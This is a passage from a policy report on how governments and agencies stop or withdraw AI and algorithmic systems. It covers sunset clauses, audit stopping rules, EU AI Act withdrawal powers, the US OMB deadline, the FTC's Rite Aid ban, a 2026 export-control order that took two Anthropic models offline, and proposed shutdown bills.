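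Congress had not decided to end the surveillance, but its members could not agree on terms, especially on whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Many in both parties want to restore the law. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that over 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure does not show how much of the information officials could have obtained in other ways. Two Senate committee chairs did not write to ask for a list of alternative methods until 6 June, six days before the lapse. They also suggested an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

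The deadlines may have done more to get programs fixed than to end them. When Congress extended Section 702 in 2024, it wrote the FBI's approval procedures for searches of Americans' data into law. These searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI already had approval procedures before the new law, so the law may not explain much of the fall.

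Supporters can avoid a separate debate by putting the renewal into a bill that Congress has to pass. In November 2026 some members wanted to add the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill, and more than 25 civil society groups objected. Guariglia (2026) argued in *EFF to Congress* that mass surveillance was too important to handle this way. On 18 November it was still unclear whether the bill would include the renewal.

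### A French trial with an end date

France gave an AI system an expiry date and then had trouble keeping to it. A law of May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, let the authorities run algorithms on images from security cameras and drones at sporting, recreational and cultural events to look for signs of danger such as sudden crowd movements. When opponents asked for a limit of 1 January 2025, the chair of the law committee replied that the trial would end on 31 December 2024 (Assemblée nationale, 2023), but the law set the date at 31 March 2025.

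The evaluation did not settle whether the software was worth keeping. In a report, the upper house, the Sénat, blamed the way the authorities had run the trial. It found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and gave several reasons to extend the trial. But an expiry date is supposed to make weak evidence count against the system. Extending a trial because the evidence is weak puts the burden of proof back on the critics.

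The government had meanwhile tried to use a bill on transport security to move the end date to 31 December 2027 (Assemblée nationale's *Amendement No 237 (Rect)*). This would have added 33 months to a trial of about 22 months. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council found that the extension had no link, even indirect, with the original bill, as the campaign group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a later case. By then the original end date had passed, so the permission had lapsed.

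Supporters then tried again, and one speaker in committee defended an extension to 2028, arguing that the first trial had been too short, according to the Assemblée nationale. In February 2026 another deputy complained that the trial would now run until March 2027 despite an unconvincing evaluation (Assemblée nationale, 2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic video surveillance among the subjects of another law, which the Constitutional Council upheld almost entirely that summer.

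The expiry date interrupted the French system, which a permanent permission would not have done. It did so because the constitution stops the government from attaching an extension to an unrelated bill. The American groups fighting the defence bill have no such rule. A council that wants its expiry dates to matter could require a published evaluation, then a separate vote, before each renewal.

### Trials that measure both sides

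Officials often keep a system because its benefits are easy to see and its harm is diffuse, or because they have no good evidence about either. A staged launch can provide that evidence. The agency has a random half of its offices start using the system, while the rest work as before for six months or a year.

Comparing offices with and without a tool can reveal harm that a before-and-after comparison misses. Suppose clerks wrongly reject 7 in 100 valid claims before the tool arrives and 6 in 100 afterwards, while the figure falls to 4 in offices without it, perhaps because the government simplified the rules. The tool is then probably causing two wrongful rejections in every 100 valid claims. The people rejected could not have discovered this from their letters. Researchers detected ShotSpotter's effect on other emergency calls in much the same way.

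A staged launch also limits dependence, since the offices without the tool keep their staff and routines. If the results are bad, those offices can help the others go back to working without it. If the tool is good, however, half the claimants have to wait for it. A short trial also shows little about rare failures, or about how well staff would work without the tool after using it for several years.

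An agency can learn something about a tool without letting it affect decisions. Johnson and colleagues describe a test of Missouri's draft home-care rule in which nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients. The draft gave nobody a benefit they would later defend, but the test could not show how assessors would behave once the scores counted.

A trial can still turn into ordinary use, as Oregon's pilot did. France's trial had an end date and an official evaluation, but the evaluation could not settle the main question. Amsterdam's pilot did settle it, and an alderman had to act on the result. An agency therefore needs to choose its comparison and name the decision-maker before it sets an end date.

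### Who has to prove what

The official who launched a system may be the worst person to judge its results. One answer is to agree beforehand what evidence would end the system's use, and to have someone else assess that evidence. Chappidi and Singh mention a proposal of this kind by Bhatt and Sargeant, called "algorithmic resignation", in which an organisation would deliberately stop using a deployed algorithm under certain conditions.

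In many large clinical trials, an independent data monitoring board sees the results as they accumulate, while the doctors treating patients do not know who is receiving which treatment. The board advises the sponsor to continue or stop, partly according to limits in the trial plan. In 2002 the board for a large US trial of combined hormone therapy, part of the Women's Health Initiative, recommended ending it about three years early because the increase in breast cancers had crossed such a limit. Doctors had already been prescribing the therapy for years.

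For an algorithm, the rule must also specify who bears the burden of proof. Suppose no more than 2 per cent of a fraud-detection system's flags may be wrong. Each year, auditors check 1,000 flags chosen at random and, because a sample gives only an estimate, calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true error rate. If critics must prove harm, the system stops only when the whole interval is above 2 per cent. If the agency must prove safety, the system lapses unless the whole interval is below 2 per cent.

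| Wrong flags in 1,000 | 95 per cent interval | If critics must prove harm | If the agency must prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | About 2.4% to 4.6% | Stops | Lapses |
| 15 | About 0.7% to 2.3% | Continues | Lapses |
| 10 | About 0.4% to 1.6% | Continues | Continues |

If the auditors find between 13 and 30 wrong flags in 1,000, the burden of proof decides the outcome. An agency that requires proof of safety before launch and proof of harm afterwards will refuse a new system with 13 wrong flags but withdraw a deployed one only at 31. This gap exists even with no lobbying, bias or removal costs. Huber found the same difference between American rules for new and old risks.

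Both rules sometimes give the wrong result. If the agency must prove safety, a system with a true error rate of 1 per cent will fail about one audit in five by chance. If critics must prove harm, a system with a true rate of 3 per cent will stay in use slightly more than half the time. A larger audit makes both errors less likely. If 1.5 per cent of the audited flags are wrong, auditors would need to check about 2,300 flags to show that the true rate is below 2 per cent.

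The burden of proof also affects whether an agency wants an audit. An agency that must prove the system is safe in order to keep it needs a large audit sample, while one that can keep the system until somebody proves harm has little reason to pay for an audit.

Auditors who check a system more often need a stricter standard of evidence for stopping it. Suppose they took a fresh sample of 1,000 flags every month and the true error rate was exactly 2 per cent. Under the rule that critics must prove harm, they would have about a one in seven chance of stopping the system by mistake within a year. Medical monitoring boards reduce this risk by demanding stronger evidence at early checks.

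A stopping rule will not help if the agency controls the evidence. Officials misled the Ombudsman who reviewed Robodebt, so a review board would need direct access to the records. It should also have a published deadline and a duty to give its reasons, since a department can otherwise ignore its advice. Even an honest board may miss a harm that nobody thought to measure. For example, an audit of flagged claims would miss people who stop claiming benefits because they fear being flagged.

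### Contracts that an agency can leave

Exit terms can reduce the cost of removing a system. In the earlier example, the agency refused a system if its harm was above 8 but withdrew a deployed one only if its harm was above 13. Suppose the agency spends 1 more before launch to prepare for removal, and this cuts the removal cost from 3 to 1. It now refuses the system above 7 and withdraws it above 11. The gap shrinks only from 5 to 4, but the agency withdraws a bad system sooner. Even if removal were free, the launch cost would leave some gap.

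A short contract gives the agency regular chances to leave without paying a penalty. It works badly if the vendor can renew it automatically, or if a replacement takes two years to buy and the contract lasts one. The agency then renews because it has run out of time. The contract should therefore require a decision on renewal early enough for the agency to buy something else or retrain staff.

The contract can also entitle the agency to its data in a form that other software can read, including the inputs and results for each case. Without those records, nobody can reopen old decisions or, as Chicago found, check the vendor's claims.

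An agency's other software can send requests to a model through a portable interface, a common layer that lets programmers attach a different model without rewriting everything. This reduces but does not eliminate the kind of rebuilding that the Pentagon faced, and it may stop the agency from using features that only one vendor offers.

### Keeping the old method in working order

A contract cannot replace staff who have left. Johnson and colleagues describe how Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, gave harmful advice shortly after the association had fired its hotline staff. The association withdrew Tessa even though it no longer had the hotline to fall back on, which left people who needed help with neither.

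Expiry dates can make an AI system harder to withdraw if officials apply them to the fallback instead of the system. Arkansas gave its algorithm no end date but let its older home-care programmes expire, and so lost its approved fallback.

Keeping a fallback costs money even if nobody ever needs it. In the office described earlier, the tool adds 30 claims a week, and withdrawal means 390 fewer claims handled if the clerks have lost their skills. Suppose they spend a tenth of their time working by hand to stay in practice. The office then handles 3 fewer claims a week, or 312 over two years. If practice prevents the whole loss of skill, and we count only claims handled, it is worthwhile only if the chance of withdrawal is above 80 per cent. If they spend a twentieth of their time on it, the threshold falls to 40 per cent.

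A fallback may be a better investment than those figures suggest, because they leave out two of its benefits. If the office chooses at random which claims to handle by hand, those claims are a permanent comparison group. Officials who know that the old method works may also withdraw a harmful tool months earlier. However, the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that practice may not fully protect skills. An agency can find out whether it does only by rehearsing, for example by switching the tool off for a week and measuring the backlog and the errors.

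### When leaving is too easy

Easy exit can discourage useful investment. Suppose adapting a tool to an agency's rules would cost a vendor $600,000 and earn it an extra $200,000 a year. With a five-year contract, the vendor would earn an extra $1 million, so it would make the improvement. With a two-year contract, it would lose $200,000 unless the agency renewed, so it would invest only if it thought a second two-year term was more likely than not. An expiry date that the vendor takes seriously can therefore lead to a worse tool. Staff may hold back too, as some did at the Pentagon.

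The agency could promise to pay the vendor the missing $200,000 if the agency ends the contract after two years. This would restore the vendor's reason to invest, but it would also make withdrawal more expensive, so the agency would be slower to remove a bad tool. A better contract would cancel the payment if the tool exceeded the agreed limit on wrongful flags. The vendor would still be paid if the agency withdrew the tool because the political mood had changed.

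Withdrawal can also hurt people. If clerks wrongly flag 2.5 per cent of the people they investigate and the tool wrongly flags 1.5 per cent, ending the tool adds 100 wrongful flags for every 10,000 people flagged. In the 2 per cent example, a rule requiring proof of safety could end this tool after an audit of 1,000 flags. The limit should therefore depend on how well the fallback performs, which is another reason to keep a comparison group. Withdrawal can also take away benefits a system has granted, as ending Missouri's new home-care rule would.

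An agency can reduce this harm by withdrawing a system in stages and leaving favourable decisions in place until a person has reviewed them. But if the system is doing serious damage, withdrawing it gradually prolongs that damage.

Some effects of an AI system may outlast its withdrawal. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can influence behaviour after it expires, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. Likewise, investigators who have spent two years investigating people flagged by an algorithm may go on suspecting the same kinds of people, so an agency should check their decisions for some time after it switches the system off.

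## Laws that allow or require a running system to be stopped

An agency's own rules for stopping an AI system work only while its officials want them to. A law can give the decision to someone else, or require the owner to show that a running system is good enough to keep. The European Union and the United States both have such rules for AI, but by December 2026 officials had seldom used them to stop anything. In the most striking exception, a US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models for nearly three weeks.

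### European duties that spare older systems

Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system if the provider has reason to think it breaks the Act. High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a welfare benefit. Article 26 requires an organisation using such a system to suspend it if the organisation has reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Both duties apply even without proof that anyone has been harmed.

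Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that has good reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can itself take the system off the national market. Other member states and the European Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice the Act bans.

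Article 82 of the EU AI Act goes further than most recall law because it lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. A regulator with that power might have had grounds to question all of Arkansas's cuts in home care, not only those caused by the coding mistake.

Most of this is not yet in force. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. It delayed those duties, including the ones in Articles 20 and 26. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and education. For systems built into products that have their own EU safety rules, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of 2 August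 2028. Authorities have had the Article 79 procedure since August 2026, but until the high-risk duties start they can use it mainly against banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules.

When the duties start, Article 111 will exempt high-risk systems that are already on the market or in service, unless their design later changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas, the amendment clarified that a system qualifies if at least one unit was on the market or in service by the deadline, so a vendor can apparently keep selling identical copies afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, but a private employer's hiring tool can keep it indefinitely.

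Suppose two vendors sell hiring tools with the same flaw, one from November 2027 and the other from January 2028. Only the second vendor must test its tool, document the risks and keep records. An authority cannot order the first vendor's tool off the market for lacking tests that the law never required. Huber described this gap between old and new risks, and it is now written into an AI statute. A provider with no duty to keep records is also less likely to produce any that reveal harm. The rule gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid improving an old product afterwards. By postponing the deadline for stand-alone systems by 16 months, the Omnibus gave more of them the chance to qualify for the exemption.

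There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because safeguards cost less to design into a new tool than to add to an old one. Suppose they cost €50,000 in a new tool and €300,000 in an old one, and prevent €40,000 of harm a year. Over four years they prevent €160,000 of harm, which justifies the expense only in the new tool. Providers also built their existing systems under the rules of the time, and some may no longer have the training data that the new documents must describe. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a related reason for the delay: companies should have technical standards and guidelines before the duties apply.

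The same arithmetic shows why an exemption needs an end date. If the old tool runs for ten years, the safeguards prevent €400,000 of harm and are worth adding. Lawmakers did set end dates elsewhere in the Act. For example, generators of synthetic images, sound and text must mark their output so that other software can recognise it as artificial. Generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while later ones had to comply at once (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The Act's outright bans apply to systems of any age.

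### The deadline for American agencies

The US government chose a stricter rule for its own agencies. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told them to apply safeguards to risky AI by 1 December 2024 or stop using it, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the new memorandum merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, "high-impact". The memorandum also set a deadline of 3 April 2026.

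By then agencies had to document that they tested each high-impact system before deployment, assessed its effects, monitored it, trained its operators, kept humans in charge and offered people an appeal where appropriate. If a use did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it, and nobody had to prove harm. On paper, existing systems face the same test as new ones, which is not the case under Article 111 of the European law.

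The exceptions restore some of the difference between running and new systems. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency can seldom argue that its critical operations need a system it has never used, so the second ground mostly helps systems that staff already depend on. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, review it every year and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt, but the memorandum sets no maximum length, and Oregon's pilot lasted more than three years.

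Many of the systems in earlier sections would also fall outside the memorandum. It does not bind states or cities, and it does not cover national security systems or software that only follows rules written by people, such as Robodebt's income averaging. It creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a non-compliant system cannot rely on the memorandum in court.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 90 high-impact uses in operation with the compliance fields filled in, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements, and NASA said it had removed such uses. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot, which this report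 counts as non-deployment rather than withdrawal. The General Services Administration had not ended any uses.

Other agencies reclassified their systems instead of changing them. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that an AI records system was no longer high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same with two versions of Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. That may have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But the agency that wants to keep a system also decides whether it is high-impact, and if it decides the system is not, it no longer has to meet the safeguards or stop using it.

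Some agencies kept their systems running past the deadline. NASA's one high-impact use of AI still lacked an independent review. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventory. Homeland Security was meanwhile using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets its officers photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. FedScoop found hardly any waivers, but this does not show that agencies had complied, because an agency that can miss the deadline without consequences does not need a waiver.

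The four systems at Veterans Affairs show that a deadline can get a few running systems withdrawn without a lawsuit or a scandal. The inventories list safeguards but not error rates, so they do not show how bad those systems were. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires an agency to list a retired use in one further inventory and then allows the agency to leave it out, so anyone counting federal withdrawals will have to save each year's list.

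### A ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against private companies for unfair or deceptive practices, including those that involve AI. In December 2023 it announced a settlement with Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. The agency alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches between 2012 and 2020, which led employees to wrongly accuse customers, according to Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban* (2023). It also alleged that these actions unfairly targeted women and Black, Asian and Latino customers.

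The FTC's settlement with Rite Aid barred the company from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also required Rite Aid to discontinue any similar system whose risks to consumers it could not control. The company had to delete the photographs it had collected and, according to the FTC's announcement, any algorithms developed from them. Few withdrawals go that far. Rite Aid cannot reuse the deleted algorithms or quickly bring the system back.

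However, the order came three years after the period of alleged misuse, so it is better evidence that a regulator can stop a system from returning than that it can stop a running one. Customers could not easily have brought the case sooner, since many could not know that a computer had matched their faces.

### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which requires a named company to obtain a licence for exports that other companies may not need one for. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not check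 each user's nationality.

The government did not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic said the government cited national security and was worried about reported methods of "jailbreaking" the models, or bypassing their controls against misuse. A Reuters report published by Aaj News, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), describes a wider concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

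In late June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says that Anthropic had added safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

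The episode runs against the claim that stopping a system takes more evidence than refusing to allow it. The government did not prevent the models' release, yet it forced their withdrawal over a reported weakness without showing publicly that anyone had exploited it. However, officials may have learned of the jailbreaks only after the launch, and might have blocked the release if they had had the same information earlier. The disruption also fell on Anthropic and its customers rather than the department, whereas an agency that withdraws its own system has to find another way to do the work. An outside authority may therefore stop a system on weaker evidence than its owner would, which is useful if the system is dangerous but does harm otherwise.

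### Powers over the most capable models

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements, so here too older products get more time.

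Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter asks each company to define in advance which severe risks it would accept. The company may develop, release or use a model only while the risks stay within those limits. Otherwise, it must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. The code therefore applies the same test before and after launch. But the company sets the limits and does the first assessment, and it may judge borderline results more leniently once the model has customers and brings in revenue.

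American law has no equivalent power to order a model withdrawn. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is forming around rules that make developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such a framework can commit a company to withdraw a model, but it does not give a regulator the power to order the withdrawal. Several proposals in Congress would give a regulator that power.

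The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of a system it considered capable of "catastrophic harm". Officials would therefore not have to wait for an accident. However, the ability to shut a system down would not reduce dependence on it, as the Pentagon found when it removed Claude.

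*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

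Requiring approval before release would raise the standard for launching, but would not by itself make withdrawal easier. A company could cite its approval in a later dispute, much as Robodebt's defenders could cite the Ombudsman's clearance. The SAFE draft deals with running models more directly, by letting the secretary issue emergency orders to halt them almost as soon as the law passed. Most of its other measures would start 18 months later, by which time companies could have released several generations of models. None of the bills is law, and any not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

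Anthropic circulated its own draft AI bill in October. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington could prohibit a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The draft would therefore set the same very high threshold for stopping a model already in use as for blocking its release. A model steadily causing smaller harms could stay on sale, and so could one whose worst effects were likely but several years away. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Anthropic said it would revise the text after similar complaints from safety advocates, according to Stanciuc (2026),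 in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Burden of proof | Time limit | Uses by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Suspected breach by a high-risk system | The provider | Reason to suspect a breach is enough | Immediate action | Duty not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A system presents a risk | National authority | Authority must find a breach | At most 15 working days to comply | No withdrawal order appears to be public |
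| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Concerns about a general-purpose model | European Commission | Commission must find the step necessary and appropriate | None fixed | No withdrawal order appears to be public |
| OMB memorandum | A high-impact use lacks safeguards | The agency using it | Agency must document the safeguards | 3 April 2026 | A few uses retired or moved back |
| FTC action | Unfair or deceptive practice | FTC and a court | FTC must prove its case or reach a settlement | None fixed | Rite Aid, after the alleged misuse |
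| Export controls | National security concern | Commerce Department | Company must obtain a licence | None fixed | Two Anthropic models, June 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Unacceptable danger | Commerce secretary | Company must meet government standards | Most measures start after 18 months | Not law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent, catastrophic risk | Federal judge | Government must show the risk | None reported | Not law |

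### Too little use and the wrong use

Some critics doubt that these powers matter because they have rarely been used. A rarely used power can still be effective if the threat is credible, as the FDA's was to drug companies, but an agency that misses OMB's deadline has so far had little to fear. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly argues that officials will not know when to use the proposed emergency powers unless the law defines the evidence required and somebody has rehearsed a shutdown.

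Vague triggers also make a power easier to use for political ends. The June order came less than four months after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in a dispute over its terms. The Standing, an unsigned online tracker, classifies the order as a use of government power against critics (*Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts such decisions from most ordinary court review of agency action.

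None of this shows that the order was retaliation. Jailbreaking is a real risk, and the department lifted the controls within three weeks even though its political quarrel with the company continued in court. Because the letter is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether officials would have treated a friendlier company the same way. The same discretion would let officials leave a dangerous model running because they liked its maker. That would be harder to notice, since they would not have to send a letter.

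Requiring a judge to approve an order first, as Anthropic's draft would, guards against misuse but slows the response to a real emergency. Congress could instead let an order take effect at once and lapse unless the government justified it to a judge. American courts already work this way when they issue an emergency order without hearing the other side. The order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under that limit, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its reasons by 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls.
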